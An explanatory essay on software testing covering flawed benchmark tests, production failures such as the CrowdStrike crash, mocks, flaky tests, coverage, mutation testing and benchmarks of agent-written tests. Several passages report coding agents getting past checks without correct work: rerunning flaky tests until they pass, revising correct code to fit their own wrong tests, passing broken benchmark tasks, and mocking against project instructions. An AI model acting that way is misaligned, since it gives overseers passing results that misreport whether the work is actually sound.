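At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 Verified tasks, and another team checked every problem they reported, so the judgements are fairly reliable. But the review covered only tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, so the 59.4% does not apply to the other 362.

OpenAI reviewed the 286 flagged tasks in Pro in two ways. In one review, software agents examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task. The estimate of about 30% lies between the two results. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so the true share could be higher.

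Models can pass broken tasks. OpenAI reports that scores on the public tasks reached 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731. Even the lower count of broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Loose tests were the main fault in only about 30 tasks, according to the agent-assisted review. So the model must have passed at least 26 tasks with some other main fault, perhaps by guessing an unstated detail or remembering it from training.

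OpenAI attributes much of the trouble to developers having written the tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues. They had no reason to allow for every other way to solve the problem.

### Why reducing one error tends to increase the other

If a program must pass every test in a suite, adding a test can only shrink the set of programs that the suite accepts. As Wu and colleagues note, whether the newly rejected programs are wrong depends on the new test's oracle. A good test rejects only wrong programs, but one that also enforces an unstated detail rejects some correct programs too.

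Small mistakes in the tests add up. Suppose each new test has a 1% chance of rejecting a given correct program, independently of the other tests. After 50 new tests, the share of correct programs that still pass is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

so the suite now rejects 39% of them. The real figure would probably be lower, because several tests may depend on the same unstated detail, such as a function name, and reject the same programs.

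Both effects appeared when researchers ran generated tests on 257 patches that earlier reviewers had labelled correct. According to Wu and colleagues, the tests flagged 16 patches, and inspection showed that ten were wrong and the other six flags were false alarms. SWE-ABS, a project to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified, found that new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks were tied to the reference patch and had to be revised or removed.

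Loosening a test has the opposite effect. If the hotel's test accepts any wording for the error message, it no longer fails correct functions because of their wording, but it also passes a function that gives a misleading message.

Better information about what the program should do can reduce both errors. If the hotel's manager decides that a day guest pays for one night, the tester can require exactly 1 for that booking, and the programmer can read the same rule before writing the function. A formal specification can state such rules precisely, but someone must still decide what day guests should pay.

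## What a test environment leaves out of a real deployment

Even if the hotel decides what day guests should pay and every expected value in its test suite is right, a pass holds only for the environment in which the test ran. Programmers use "production" to mean the machines, data and connected services that real users depend on. A typical test starts with a small, fresh database, one user and a working network, while production has years of stored bookings, thousands of users at once and parts that break. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a collection of 950 public incident reports from five large cloud systems, includes configuration errors, failed dependencies, exhausted resources and infrastructure faults as well as ordinary bugs.

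### Conditions that tests rarely reproduce

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, traced 198 failures that users had reported in five systems that store and process data across many machines. Some of the failures depended on how much data had built up. For example, HBase, a database, splits any part of a table that grows past a set size in two. In one case, the file system returned an error during a split, after HBase had deleted the record of the old part but before it had created the new ones. HBase logged the error and carried on, and the users lost the data. A test on a small table would miss this failure because it never starts a split. The researchers also found that 38% of the failures occur only in systems that have been running for a long time.

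Configuration changes played a part in 23% of the failures. In most of those cases the new setting was valid, but it turned on a feature that may have had few users. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of incident reports, describes a wrong setting that did no harm until two processes crashed at almost the same time.

Programs also depend on other services, whose owners update them on their own schedules. Liu, Lu and colleagues studied hundreds of severe incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud for *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (2019). Changes in data formats accounted for 21% of the software bugs that caused them, since one component can still be using the old format after another has switched to the new one. A service can also become unavailable. *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024) reproduces the record of an incident in which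 a synchronisation job could not handle the loss of a service it relied on.

Another HBase failure depended on timing. A server lost its network connection, so the coordinating machine treated it as dead and began recovering the server's data from its log. The server then came back, started a new log and accepted new writes. The coordinator handed the data to a replacement server using only the old log, so the new writes were lost. If the same writes had arrived slightly later, after the handover, HBase would have kept them.

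Redis, a system that keeps data in memory, failed under load. When more than a thousand clients connected at once, they exceeded an operating system limit. Redis mishandled the resulting error, and the whole cluster hung. A test with one client or a hundred would have passed.

In a partial failure, some machines stop while others keep going. MapReduce, a system for large computations, had code for restarts of its resource manager, but that code only logged a message and contained a "TODO" comment. When the manager restarted, jobs hung, and a user reported having to log in to each of 4,000 machines to kill the leftover processes.

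Changing a server's time zone can expose an existing fault in the code. If the hotel moves its nights function from a server on universal time to one on Central European Time, the function stops counting the night of 29 March, so guests get it free, although nobody has changed the code or the tests. The physical location of the hardware matters too. *Failures and Fixes* describes an incident in which one router failure took down a data centre and all the systems in it.

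People also do things in orders that the developers didn't try, like the JetUML users who began with Undo. In one failure in HDFS, a file system that keeps copies of each block of data on several machines, a user uploaded a block while only one storage server was running, then added data to it. An operator then started a second server. The coordinator requested a copy of the block using its old version number, but the first server held the newer version and rejected every request. The block stayed on one machine, where a single broken disk could destroy it. Each of the three actions was harmless alone. Yuan and colleagues found that the order mattered in 88% of the failures that needed several events.

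### Mocks repeat their author's assumptions

Programmers keep some of these conditions out of their tests on purpose. A test that charges a real credit card, or waits for another company's server, is slow and unpredictable. They therefore replace the real service with a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared answers or records how the program called it. (Specialists distinguish several kinds of stand-in, but most programmers call them all mocks.)

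Suppose the hotel's programmer thinks the payment service takes amounts in euros, when it takes cents. The booking program sends 120 for a €120 room. The programmer's mock accepts 120 and returns "paid", so the test passes. In production, the guest pays €1.20. More tests against this mock will not find the mistake, because the programmer made it in both the program and the mock.

Hora and Robbes (2026) point out in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* that an accurate mock can become wrong if the real code changes and the mock isn't updated.

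A mock may also record too little. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) examined attempts to fix a bug in Django, a web framework, that left the command to flush an output (send any waiting text at once) with no effect. In two runs, a Qwen coding model wrote the same patch, which flushed after every write but left the flush command broken. The project's test writes text, flushes, writes again, and checks whether the mock recorded any flush. The patch passed because the writes had triggered flushes.

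When Gao cleared the mock's record after the first write and then gave the flush command, the patch failed. It also crashed on outputs that support writing but not flushing, which the original code handled. This is one patch for one issue, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

Hora and Robbes measured how often coding agents use mocks. They collected about 1.25 million commits (saved sets of changes) made in 2025 to 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Agents had written or co-written 48,563 of them. The researchers identified the commits that changed test files and searched those files for new names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake".

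| | Commits by agents | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all commits that change tests | 23% | 13% |
| Share of test commits that add mocks | 36% | 26% |
| The same share in the median project with 10 to 49 agent commits | 27% | 24% |
| The same share in the median project with 50 or more agent commits | 36% | 28% |

The ten-point gap in the second row partly reflects which projects use agents. Within the same project, the gap was negligible where agents made few commits and small where they made many. Code that a developer copied from a chatbot would count among the commits not made by agents, which may narrow the gap.

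The study shows that agents add mocks somewhat more often, but not that they add too many. Hora and Robbes leave it to later work to judge whether a real object would have served in each case. An agent in a sealed workspace may have no access to the real service. Instructions only partly prevent mocking. One project told agents never to mock anything except the language model, but the researchers still found five agent commits with mocks, two of which did not appear to fall under the exception.

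### Flaky tests

Tests that use real services, real clocks and several threads can also be flaky, which means they pass on some runs and fail on others although nobody has changed the code. The cause may be a slow network, data left over from an earlier test, or two threads that finish in a different order, but it can also be obscure. When Gao removed the explicit flush from the Django test, the check still passed on a correct patch, apparently because Python flushes an output object when it discards it. Keeping a reference to the object made the same check fail.

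Small rates of flakiness add up quickly in a large suite. If each of 1,000 tests fails by chance once in 1,000 runs, independently of the others, the chance that a run on correct code has at least one failure is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

Suppose also that 5 changes in 100 contain a fault that the suite always catches. About 65 of the 100 runs will then fail, 60 of them on changes without a fault. A team that investigates every failure will spend most of its time on false alarms, so people learn to run the suite again and accept the change if it passes.

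The habit is reasonable for most of those failures, but it hides real faults that depend on timing. If two threads interfere and lose a booking in one run out of fifty, a test that catches the fault will pass on a rerun 98% of the time. A coding agent that works until the suite passes can get past the failure just by running the test again. Of the 198 failures that Yuan and colleagues studied, 51 did not reliably recur when the same events happened in the same order. Some were so sensitive to timing that adding one line of logging could make them disappear.

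Teams can make a flaky test stable by replacing the unpredictable part with a mock, but the test no longer covers the interaction that made it flaky.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which includes a sensor that runs on each customer's computer. On Windows, the sensor includes a driver in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how an update that contained no code caused such crashes.

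The company frequently sends the sensor files of patterns that describe suspicious behaviour. A component called the Content Interpreter compares these patterns with activity on the computer. In February 2024, sensor version 7.11 added a category of pattern for attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The file that defined the category listed 21 input fields, but the sensor code that called the interpreter supplied only 20 values.

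The mismatch got through several checks. It caused no trouble for months because every pattern had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard accepts any value, so the interpreter did not need to read the missing value.

| Check | Why it did not reveal the mismatch |
|---|---|
| 12 automated test cases | All the patterns had a wildcard in field 21 |
| Stress test on several operating systems and workloads | The test pattern accepted any value |
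| Earlier releases of patterns to customers | They too had a wildcard in field 21 |
| Content Validator, which checks new patterns | It relied on the definition, which promised 21 values |

CrowdStrike released an update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update contained two new patterns in this category, one of which had a specific criterion in field 21. The next time Windows reported communication between programs, the interpreter tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, and the computer crashed.

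A machine crash is obvious, so detecting the fault required no subtle oracle. The suite lacked one input, a pattern with something other than a wildcard in field 21. Under NIST's method of counting, a single condition was enough to trigger this fault. CrowdStrike had chosen its 12 test cases by hand to represent normal operation, in which field 21 had always held a wildcard until that day. Tests drawn from an operational profile of past use would have missed the fault for the same reason.

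The validator failed much as a mock does, because it checked the new pattern against an incorrect description of the sensor instead of the sensor itself. CrowdStrike also puts each sensor release through Microsoft's certification tests, but only with the pattern files that exist at the time. The tests of the sensor version that introduced the mismatch therefore didn't include the file that crashed the machines, which came about five months later.

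CrowdStrike has since added staged release for these updates. A new pattern goes first to a small group of machines, called a canary, and then to larger and larger groups. Between stages, the company waits and collects data on crashes, false alarms and slow performance. On 19 July, the machines in the first group would probably have crashed soon after receiving the file, and CrowdStrike could have stopped the release before most customers got it. But staging would not have exposed the mismatch earlier, because the patterns CrowdStrike released before July worked.

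The company sends these patterns separately from the sensor so that it can respond quickly to new attacks. Waiting between deployment rings leaves the remaining customers without the new protection for longer.

### Neglect or impossibility

Yuan and colleagues give good reasons to think that developers can reproduce production well enough to test for its failures. They drew their 198 failures at random from severe reports in the issue trackers of Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. Two people examined each failure, and the team reproduced 73. Three machines were enough to trigger 98% of the failures, and 90% needed no more than three events. Developers could reproduce 77% of the failures with a unit test.

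Forty-eight of the failures were catastrophic, meaning all or most users lost access or data. In 92% of these, the software detected an error that need not have been serious and then handled it badly.

- In 35%, the error-handling code contained a trivial mistake. It did nothing beyond writing to the log, shut down the whole cluster over a minor error, or still held a "TODO" comment.
- In another 23%, the code was so wrong that any test that ran it would have exposed the fault.
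- In the remaining 34%, the developers had overlooked a more complicated situation.

Simple checks could have caught the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures, or about 28 of 48. The researchers built Aspirator, a tool that looks for trivial mistakes without running the program. On nine systems it found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices, and developers fixed or confirmed 143 of these.

The CrowdStrike case fits this argument. On the day of the crash, the company developed a check that compares the number of fields defined with the number supplied.

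But reproducing a failure is much easier than foreseeing it. The unit tests for the 77% of failures reproduce sequences of events that the researchers already knew. Before the failure, a developer would have had to pick that sequence out of an enormous number of possible ones. The advice to test error-handling code is stronger, because a developer can find that code in advance and work out how to reach it.

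The five systems also differ from most business software. None of the 198 failures depended on particular values in the users' data, whereas the hotel's March fault depends entirely on the dates. An issue tracker for a database also will not contain many of the mistakes its users make when configuring it.

In *How to Fight Production Incidents?*, Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues (2022) studied 152 severe incidents in Microsoft Teams, using the reports that staff wrote afterwards. Code bugs caused 27.0% of the incidents and configuration bugs 12.5%, according to Satarin (2023) in a talk of the same name. The other 60% began with infrastructure, deployment, failed dependencies, databases, networks or authentication.

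A test of the program alone would not prevent a network fault, but it could show what the program does when the network fails. In the catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues studied, the damage usually came from the program's response. Testing could therefore have helped with some of the incidents in the 60%.

The Teams study classified the reasons why monitoring missed the incidents, but not the reasons why testing did. It also looked for work that automation could take over. Testing was the most common opportunity, at about 32% of incidents if configuration tests are included, and the study identified no clear opportunity in another 32%. It left out about 35% of incidents because their reports were incomplete.

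### Fault injection, gradual release and monitoring

Developers can simulate some of production on one machine. To test their fix for the lost writes, the HBase developers started three processes that acted as a small cluster, ran the server and its coordinator through the recovery, and sent writes at the moment when they could be lost. Tests like this need tools that someone has to build and maintain. Redis had a more limited test framework, which could not simulate a failed machine, and only 58% of its failures could be reproduced with a unit test, compared with 73% to 87% for the other four systems. A simulator can also have the same weakness as a mock, because it includes only the behaviour its authors thought of.

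Fault injection deliberately causes failures in a running system. *How Bad Can a Bug Get?* (2019) describes tools that imitate lost network connections, unavailable storage and crashed remote processes. These tools find many faults, but the Azure bugs that Liu and colleagues studied had survived tests that restarted machines, moved data and injected random faults. The developers of Hadoop, the project that includes HDFS and MapReduce, also had their own fault-injection tool. According to Yuan and colleagues, the remaining failures often need a rare sequence of events before the injected fault does harm. They suggest starting from the error-handling code and working backwards to a test that reaches it.

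Some teams inject faults into production itself, which removes the difference between the test and production environments but puts real users at risk. In O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)*, Google staff recall that the company once considered some of its disaster exercises too dangerous to run. Several teams worked for a long time on the weaknesses that made them dangerous, and many of the exercises are now routine automated tests.

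Gradual release also exposes a change to real conditions, but puts fewer users at risk. A practitioner's count in *Incidents* (2019) suggests this is worth doing, since more than two-thirds of just over 100 critical incidents followed one or more changes. The count may overstate the effect of changes, because in a system that changes every day, some change will precede almost any incident. Reversing a recent change is also a quick remedy. In the Teams study, staff dealt with 47% of configuration bugs by rolling back and 21% by correcting the configuration.

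The first group of users still gets the faulty version, and a small group may not reveal a rare fault. If a program miscalculates one booking in 10,000 and the first ring handles 3,000 bookings, the ring will see no error at all with a probability of

$$0.9999^{3000} \approx 0.74$$

Old and new versions also have to run side by side during the release and read each other's data, which is where Azure's format bugs came from. Rolling back to the old version can't restore data that the new one has deleted.

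Both methods depend on monitoring, the automatic collection of measurements and alarms from the running system. In about 17% of the Teams incidents, monitors were missing or did not collect the necessary data. Code bugs and failed dependencies took the longest to detect. Wang, Bansal and colleagues conclude in *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps* that developers should test more before release for failures that are hard to monitor. Increment's *I test in prod* argues that responsible teams test both before release and in production, because every release is a new combination of program, machines, users and time.

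Monitoring also brings back the oracle problem. The hotel could set an alarm for any stay priced at zero, but the alarm would go off only after a guest had received the wrong price, and it would miss a week billed as six nights.

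## Measuring the strength of a test suite, including suites written by models

Before release, a team would like to know how many of the program's faults its tests can catch, but it has no list of those faults. Programmers instead measure how much of the code the tests run, or how many deliberately planted faults the tests detect.

### Coverage

Line coverage is the share of a program's executable lines that run at least once during the tests. Branch coverage is the share of the program's branches that the tests take, where a branch is one possible outcome of a decision in the code. An `if` has two branches, one for when its condition is true and one for when it is false. Suppose a booking program takes 10% off the price if the guest is a member, and the only test uses a member. The test runs every line of that rule, so line coverage is 100%, but branch coverage is 50% because the test never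 takes the branch for non-members.

Here is the hotel's nights function again, with a check that refuses bookings whose dates are in the wrong order. (The `//` divides and rounds down.)

```python
def nights(arrival, departure):
    seconds = midnight(departure) - midnight(arrival)
    if seconds < 0:
        raise ValueError("Departure must be after arrival")
    return seconds // 86400
```

The three January tests run three of the four lines in the body and one of the two branches. A fourth test, with arrival on 6 January and departure on 5 January, raises line and branch coverage to 100%, but the guest who arrives on 29 March still pays nothing. The error is in the last line, which all three January tests run with numbers it handles correctly.

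Some kinds of coverage are stricter. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) describes modified condition coverage, which requires $2^n$ tests for a decision that combines $n$ conditions. A US aviation standard requires a similar kind of coverage for the most critical aircraft software. Modified condition coverage would not help in the hotel example, because the function's only decision has a single condition and the tests already cover both its true and false cases.

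### Mutation testing

In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program and puts one small fault into each. These copies are called mutants. The tool runs the test suite on every mutant, and the suite detects a mutant if at least one test fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite detects.

Below are six mutants of the nights function, with the results of the four tests.

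| Change | What the mutant does | Detected? |
|---|---|---|
| `-` becomes `+` | Returns about 41,000 nights for 5 January | yes |
| `< 0` becomes `> 0` | Refuses every ordinary stay | yes |
| The `raise` line does nothing | Returns −1 if the dates are in the wrong order | yes |
| `86400` becomes `86401` | Returns 0 for a single night | yes |
| `< 0` becomes `<= 0` | Refuses day guests | no |
| `< 0` becomes `< -1` | Behaves exactly like the original | no |

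The score is 4 out of 6, or 67%. The mutant that refuses day guests survives because of a real gap in the tests, since none has a guest who arrives and leaves on the same date. A fifth test for that case would detect the mutant.

No test can detect the last mutant. The midnights of two different dates are never one second apart, so the function behaves the same whether it compares with 0 or −1. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the count, which makes the score 4 out of 5 with the four tests and 5 out of 5 with the new one. Inozemtseva and Holmes give another example, a loop that counts up by ones and stops when the counter equals 10. Changing the stopping condition to "10 or more" doesn't change what the loop does.

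No program can decide for every mutant whether it is equivalent, so people have to inspect the survivors, and they can easily misjudge one. If 86,400 becomes 86,399, the mutant passes all five tests and looks equivalent. It first differs from the original on a stay of 3,600 nights that begins in winter time and ends in summer time. (On that stay the mutant is right and the original is one night short.)

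With the fifth test, the hotel's suite has full coverage and a mutation score of 100% on this set, but the function still gives away the night of 29 March. Each of the six mutants is a copy of this faulty function with one more fault added, and tests can detect all six added faults without a clock change.

### Whether the scores track real faults

Suites with high coverage tend to find more faults, but they also tend to contain more tests. To separate the effects of coverage and size, Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 suites at random from the tests of five large Java programs, in fixed sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests. For each suite they measured coverage and the share of mutants it detected. They then calculated the rank correlation between these measures, which is 1 if both rank the suites in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

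When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored suite size, the correlation between coverage and effectiveness was about 0.8 to 0.95 in all five programs. Among suites of the same size, it was always lower. It fell from about 0.85 to almost zero for Joda Time, a library for dates and times, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents. Stricter kinds of coverage gave nearly the same results as the simplest. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage may reveal untested code, but high coverage doesn't show that a suite is effective, so teams shouldn't set a coverage figure as a target.

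They measured the strength of test suites with mutants, though, rather than real faults. They also counted any mutant that a program's full suite missed as equivalent to the original program, which removed 35% of the mutants of Apache POI.

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) used 357 real faults from five Java programs to check whether mutant detection is a good measure of a test suite's strength. They found that suites that detect more mutants also tend to detect more real faults, and that differences in coverage do not account for this. Andrews (2005) had earlier found that mutants resemble real faults, whereas faults that people plant by hand seem harder to detect.

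*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) describes later work that seemed to contradict these results. Papadakis and colleagues studied 231 of the same real faults. When they compared suites of equal size, as Inozemtseva and Holmes had done, the link between detecting mutants and detecting real faults almost disappeared. Gopinath and colleagues compared 250 Java projects and found a strong link between coverage and mutant detection, and taking suite size into account added nothing. Holmes, Gopinath and Just, who had been on different sides of the dispute, all co-wrote the 2020 paper.

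Chen and colleagues argue that comparing random suites of equal size is misleading. Developers write tests to exercise a feature or expose a bug, and the number of tests follows from those goals rather than being set in advance. Coverage and size rise together, so holding size fixed also removes most of the differences in coverage that the study is meant to examine.

They also point to a statistical trap. One of the 231 faults has a pool of 6,068 tests, of which 23 detect it. If a researcher draws a tenth of the pool at random, the chance of including at least one of the 23 is about

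$$1 - 0.9^{23} \approx 0.91$$

Nine in ten suites therefore find the fault, whatever their mutation scores. Because so few suites miss it, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.56 even if the two measures are perfectly related, and a researcher could mistake a strong link for a modest one. This second objection applies to the 2018 study, in which each suite either found a given fault or missed it. It applies less to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of thousands of mutants that each suite detected.

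Chen and colleagues then compared the measures in a way closer to how developers might use them. They built suites one test at a time, adding a test only if it increased coverage, or only if it detected a new mutant. Suites built either way found more of the 231 real faults than the same number of random tests did. At first, coverage was at least as good a guide as mutants, but it stopped helping early, because once the tests have run all the code, no new test can increase it. The best results came from using coverage first and then mutants, much as Google does.

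*How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults by how many tests failed and why, and found that only 9.92% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault. So a suite can have a high mutation score and still miss the few mutants that are strongly coupled to real faults. The score is more useful for comparing suites than for estimating how many faults remain.

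### Suites that agents write from a specification

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) uses mutation testing to measure how well coding agents write tests when they have a specification but no program. The researchers started with 165 open-source command-line applications, including file utilities and build tools. An agent had built a large reference suite for each application for an earlier benchmark. The researchers had another agent turn each suite into a specification of everything it tests, then refined the text until few failures could be attributed to the specification. The median specification has about 5,600 words, and the median reference suite has 679 tests.

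Here, an agent created each mutant by changing an application to break one requirement, whereas an ordinary mutation tool swaps symbols without regard to the program's purpose. The agent aimed to make one chosen reference test fail while all the others still passed, and it achieved exactly this for 73% of the 12,130 mutants (about 74 per application).

Six agents without internet access then wrote a test suite for each application. The researchers counted only tests that passed on the original application, since a test that always fails would "detect" every mutant. Separately, each agent wrote the application itself from the same specification, and the researchers ran the reference suite on the result.

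| Model behind the agent | Mutants its tests detect | Share of its tests that pass on the original | Reference tests that its own application passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

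Nearly all of the tests Opus wrote are correct, but together they miss almost half of the mutants. Someone who checked only whether the tests were correct would think the application was well tested. The agents also seem to understand what they read, since the stronger ones can build most of the application from it. But an application that passes 91.8% of 679 tests still fails about 56 of them, so there is plenty left for tests to catch.

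One possible explanation is that the agents were unsure what the application should do and avoided tests that might be wrong. To check this, Egashira and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the original application to run, in addition to the specification. The share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

The missed mutants suggest that the agents test the main function and skip the variations. One of the applications, ast-grep, searches code for patterns, and its `run` command must accept several files. One mutant searches the first file and ignores the second. Opus detected it with a two-file test, but Sol tested the command only with one file and missed it. Another ast-grep mutant produces a setup script for the wrong command shell. Opus's test requested the right script, but its oracle was too loose. It checked only that the output was long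 and mentioned some commands, so the wrong script passed.

Suite size explains part of the difference. Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contain, but Opus wrote only 9% fewer and still missed 44.5% of the mutants. Sol's score rose from 31.3% on its lowest reasoning setting to 46.5% on its highest, while the cost per application rose from $0.45 to $2.40. Opus made its own mutants to check its tests without being told to, but only for 33 of the 165 applications.

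Combining models brought little. Across all 12,130 mutants, the tests by Opus detected 54%. (This differs slightly from the 55.5% above, which averages over applications.) Adding the suites from Sol and Gemini raised the total to 59%. If the three had missed mutants independently of one another, the share that all three missed would have been roughly

$$0.46 \times 0.62 \times 0.62 \approx 0.18$$

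The actual share was 41%. Some mutants are harder to detect than others, which would produce overlap even between unrelated testers. Still, a team that adds a second and third model can't expect each to cover the gaps the others leave.

The scores may make the agents look worse than they are. The reference suite detects every mutant because the researchers dropped any that its chosen test missed. People writing tests from the same specification would probably miss some mutants too. Mutants that only one test can detect might also be unrealistically obscure. When the researchers left out an instruction to change the program's logic, one mutant failed only on the exact website names in the reference test. They added the instruction and removed such cases, but they acknowledge that the mutants still may not resemble the faults that real programmers make.

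The benchmark's specifications are far more detailed than ordinary documentation, which gives the agents an advantage. On 30 applications that their developers had documented extensively, Sol detected 25.5% of the mutants when it worked from the benchmark's specifications and 4.0% when it worked from the developers' documentation.

### Telling correct patches from wrong ones

Mutants test whether a suite rejects wrong programs, but a suite must also accept correct ones, including those that look nothing like the reference. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures both, using patches written by coding agents. The benchmark has 619 tasks, most of them from SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench. It includes 27,749 patches that pass the official tests and 54,830 that fail them, an average of 133 patches per task in total. An agent reads the issue and writes tests,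 which the researchers run on the original code, the developers' fix and every patch.

| Model behind the agent | Tests fail before the developers' fix and pass after it | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with no mistake of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
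| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.9% | 80.5% | 44.6% | 3.9% |

The last column is a strict measure, because misjudging one patch out of 133 fails a task. The leading agents' scores are also too close to rank, and the 95% interval for Sol's 9.2% runs from about 7% to 11.5%. The middle columns are more informative. Sol's tests rejected most wrong patches but accepted only half of the correct ones, though the other half includes some runs that gave no clear verdict. On the tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer jobs, they rejected 96.8% of the wrong patches and accepted 34.3% of the correct ones. A high rejection rate for wrong patches can therefore come from tests that reject most patches, including correct ones.

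This also helps explain why Sol scores 88.6% here but 37.7% on TestSuiteBench. An over-strict test gets credit for each wrong patch it rejects, even when the reason is bad. Many of the wrong patches probably don't fix the issue at all, which makes them easier to detect than a mutant that breaks one requirement out of hundreds.

Lu and colleagues closely examined a suite Sol wrote for an issue in Caddy, a web server that failed to start if its default setting listed more than one network address. Sol's test failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix, which is the usual check for a good test. But it also required an error message when the setting was empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests required, so it rejected a patch labelled correct. It also accepted a patch labelled wrong because it didn't check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do. The issue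 doesn't mention order either, so Sol's test was arguably right not to check it.

The labels come from the official tests, so they inherit those tests' faults. To reduce these errors, the researchers had a language model audit the tasks, reviewed its decisions by hand, and removed tasks whose official tests were too loose or too tied to one solution. This left 461 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro. They also dropped issues that most agents could easily reproduce, so the scores describe harder tasks than usual.

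Training can improve the tests somewhat. A small Qwen model handled 1.3% of the tasks without a mistake. Training it on examples of test writing, chosen by how well the tests had separated correct patches from wrong ones, raised this to 3.2%, and doubling the number of examples raised it to 3.9%.

### When one model writes both the program and the tests

The agent that writes the tests does not produce the mutants in TestSuiteBench or the patches in SWEPatchTest. In ordinary use, an agent tests its own program and can make the same mistake in both the program and the tests.

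Suppose a model takes "nights" to mean every date on which the guest is at the hotel. It writes a function that returns 2 for the stay from 5 to 6 January, and a test that expects 2. The test passes with complete coverage. The mutation score may be perfect too, because a mutant counts as caught when its result differs from the one the model expected. A correct function, which returns 1, would fail the test, and an agent that revises code until the tests pass would change it to return 2.

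A person who writes both the code and the tests can make the same mistake in both, but a colleague who writes the tests may read the requirement differently. Having the same model write the tests in a second request offers less protection, especially if its first answer is still in the context.

TestSuiteBench gives a rough idea of how many tests might contain such mistakes. About one in 25 of Opus's tests and one in four of Luna's failed on the original application. Some of these tests were based on a misreading of the specification, while others checked for an incidental detail or depended on timing. The benchmark can discard them because it has the original application to check them against, but a team building something new does not, so the faulty tests stay in its suite. Egashira and colleagues did not run each agent's tests on the application that agent had written, so their results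 don't show how often an agent's tests and application share a mistake.

Different models can make the same wrong assumption, so having a second model write the tests should help but won't catch every error. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked three models to add a function to jansson, a library for JSON data. GPT-4o and Ministral 3 both called `hashtable_size`, which the code did not declare, and the compiler caught the error. If both models had instead misread the requirement in the same way, the code would have compiled, and one model's tests would have passed the other's program. This single example, with fairly old models, shows only that such coincidences happen.

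### Tests that record what the code does

An agent that can see a program can avoid invalid tests by running the program and using its output as the expected result. This may be why the share of valid tests rose when Sol had the original application. Copying works in TestSuiteBench because the original is correct by definition. In ordinary work, the program may contain the fault that the tests should find, and a test based on its output will then pass despite the fault, as happened in the experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues.

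According to its description, the jansson function returns 0 if its input is not a JSON object, but the developers' code returned −1. All three models followed the description. Whether a version passes a test of this case therefore depends on whether the test was based on the description or on the developers' code.

A detail copied from a program's output can even become a requirement. The agent that built the reference suites for TestSuiteBench relied partly on how each application behaved when run. Some applications crashed on certain inputs and printed the source code position of the crash, and tests recorded that text. When another agent turned the tests into specifications, 20 of the 165 specifications required an error at an exact position, such as line 24, column 40 of a particular file. Egashira and colleagues found these requirements when they checked the results by hand, and removed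 them. Almost any edit to the source can change such a position, and it was different in every mutant. A single test that checked the line number would therefore have detected every mutant of an application, giving a mutation score of 100%.

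## Sampling programs until one passes

A suite that accepts some wrong programs does limited harm if a model writes one program and stops, but resampling gives wrong programs many chances to slip through. The method is attractive because samples are cheap. A model that solves a task once in a hundred tries has about a 63% chance of producing a correct program somewhere in a hundred samples. But the first program to pass may be a wrong one. (Developers also use this procedure, under the name rejection sampling, to collect training examples.)

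### The chance that a passing program is correct

The earlier formula for the error share among passing programs gets simpler if correct programs always pass. Let $p$ be the model's single-try accuracy, the chance that any one program is correct, and let $f$ be the suite's false-pass rate. One minus the error share is then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose $f$ is 0.1. On a task that the model solves in 30% of tries, a passing program is correct with probability 0.3/0.37, or 81%. On a task that it solves in 1% of tries, the probability is 0.01/0.109, or 9%.

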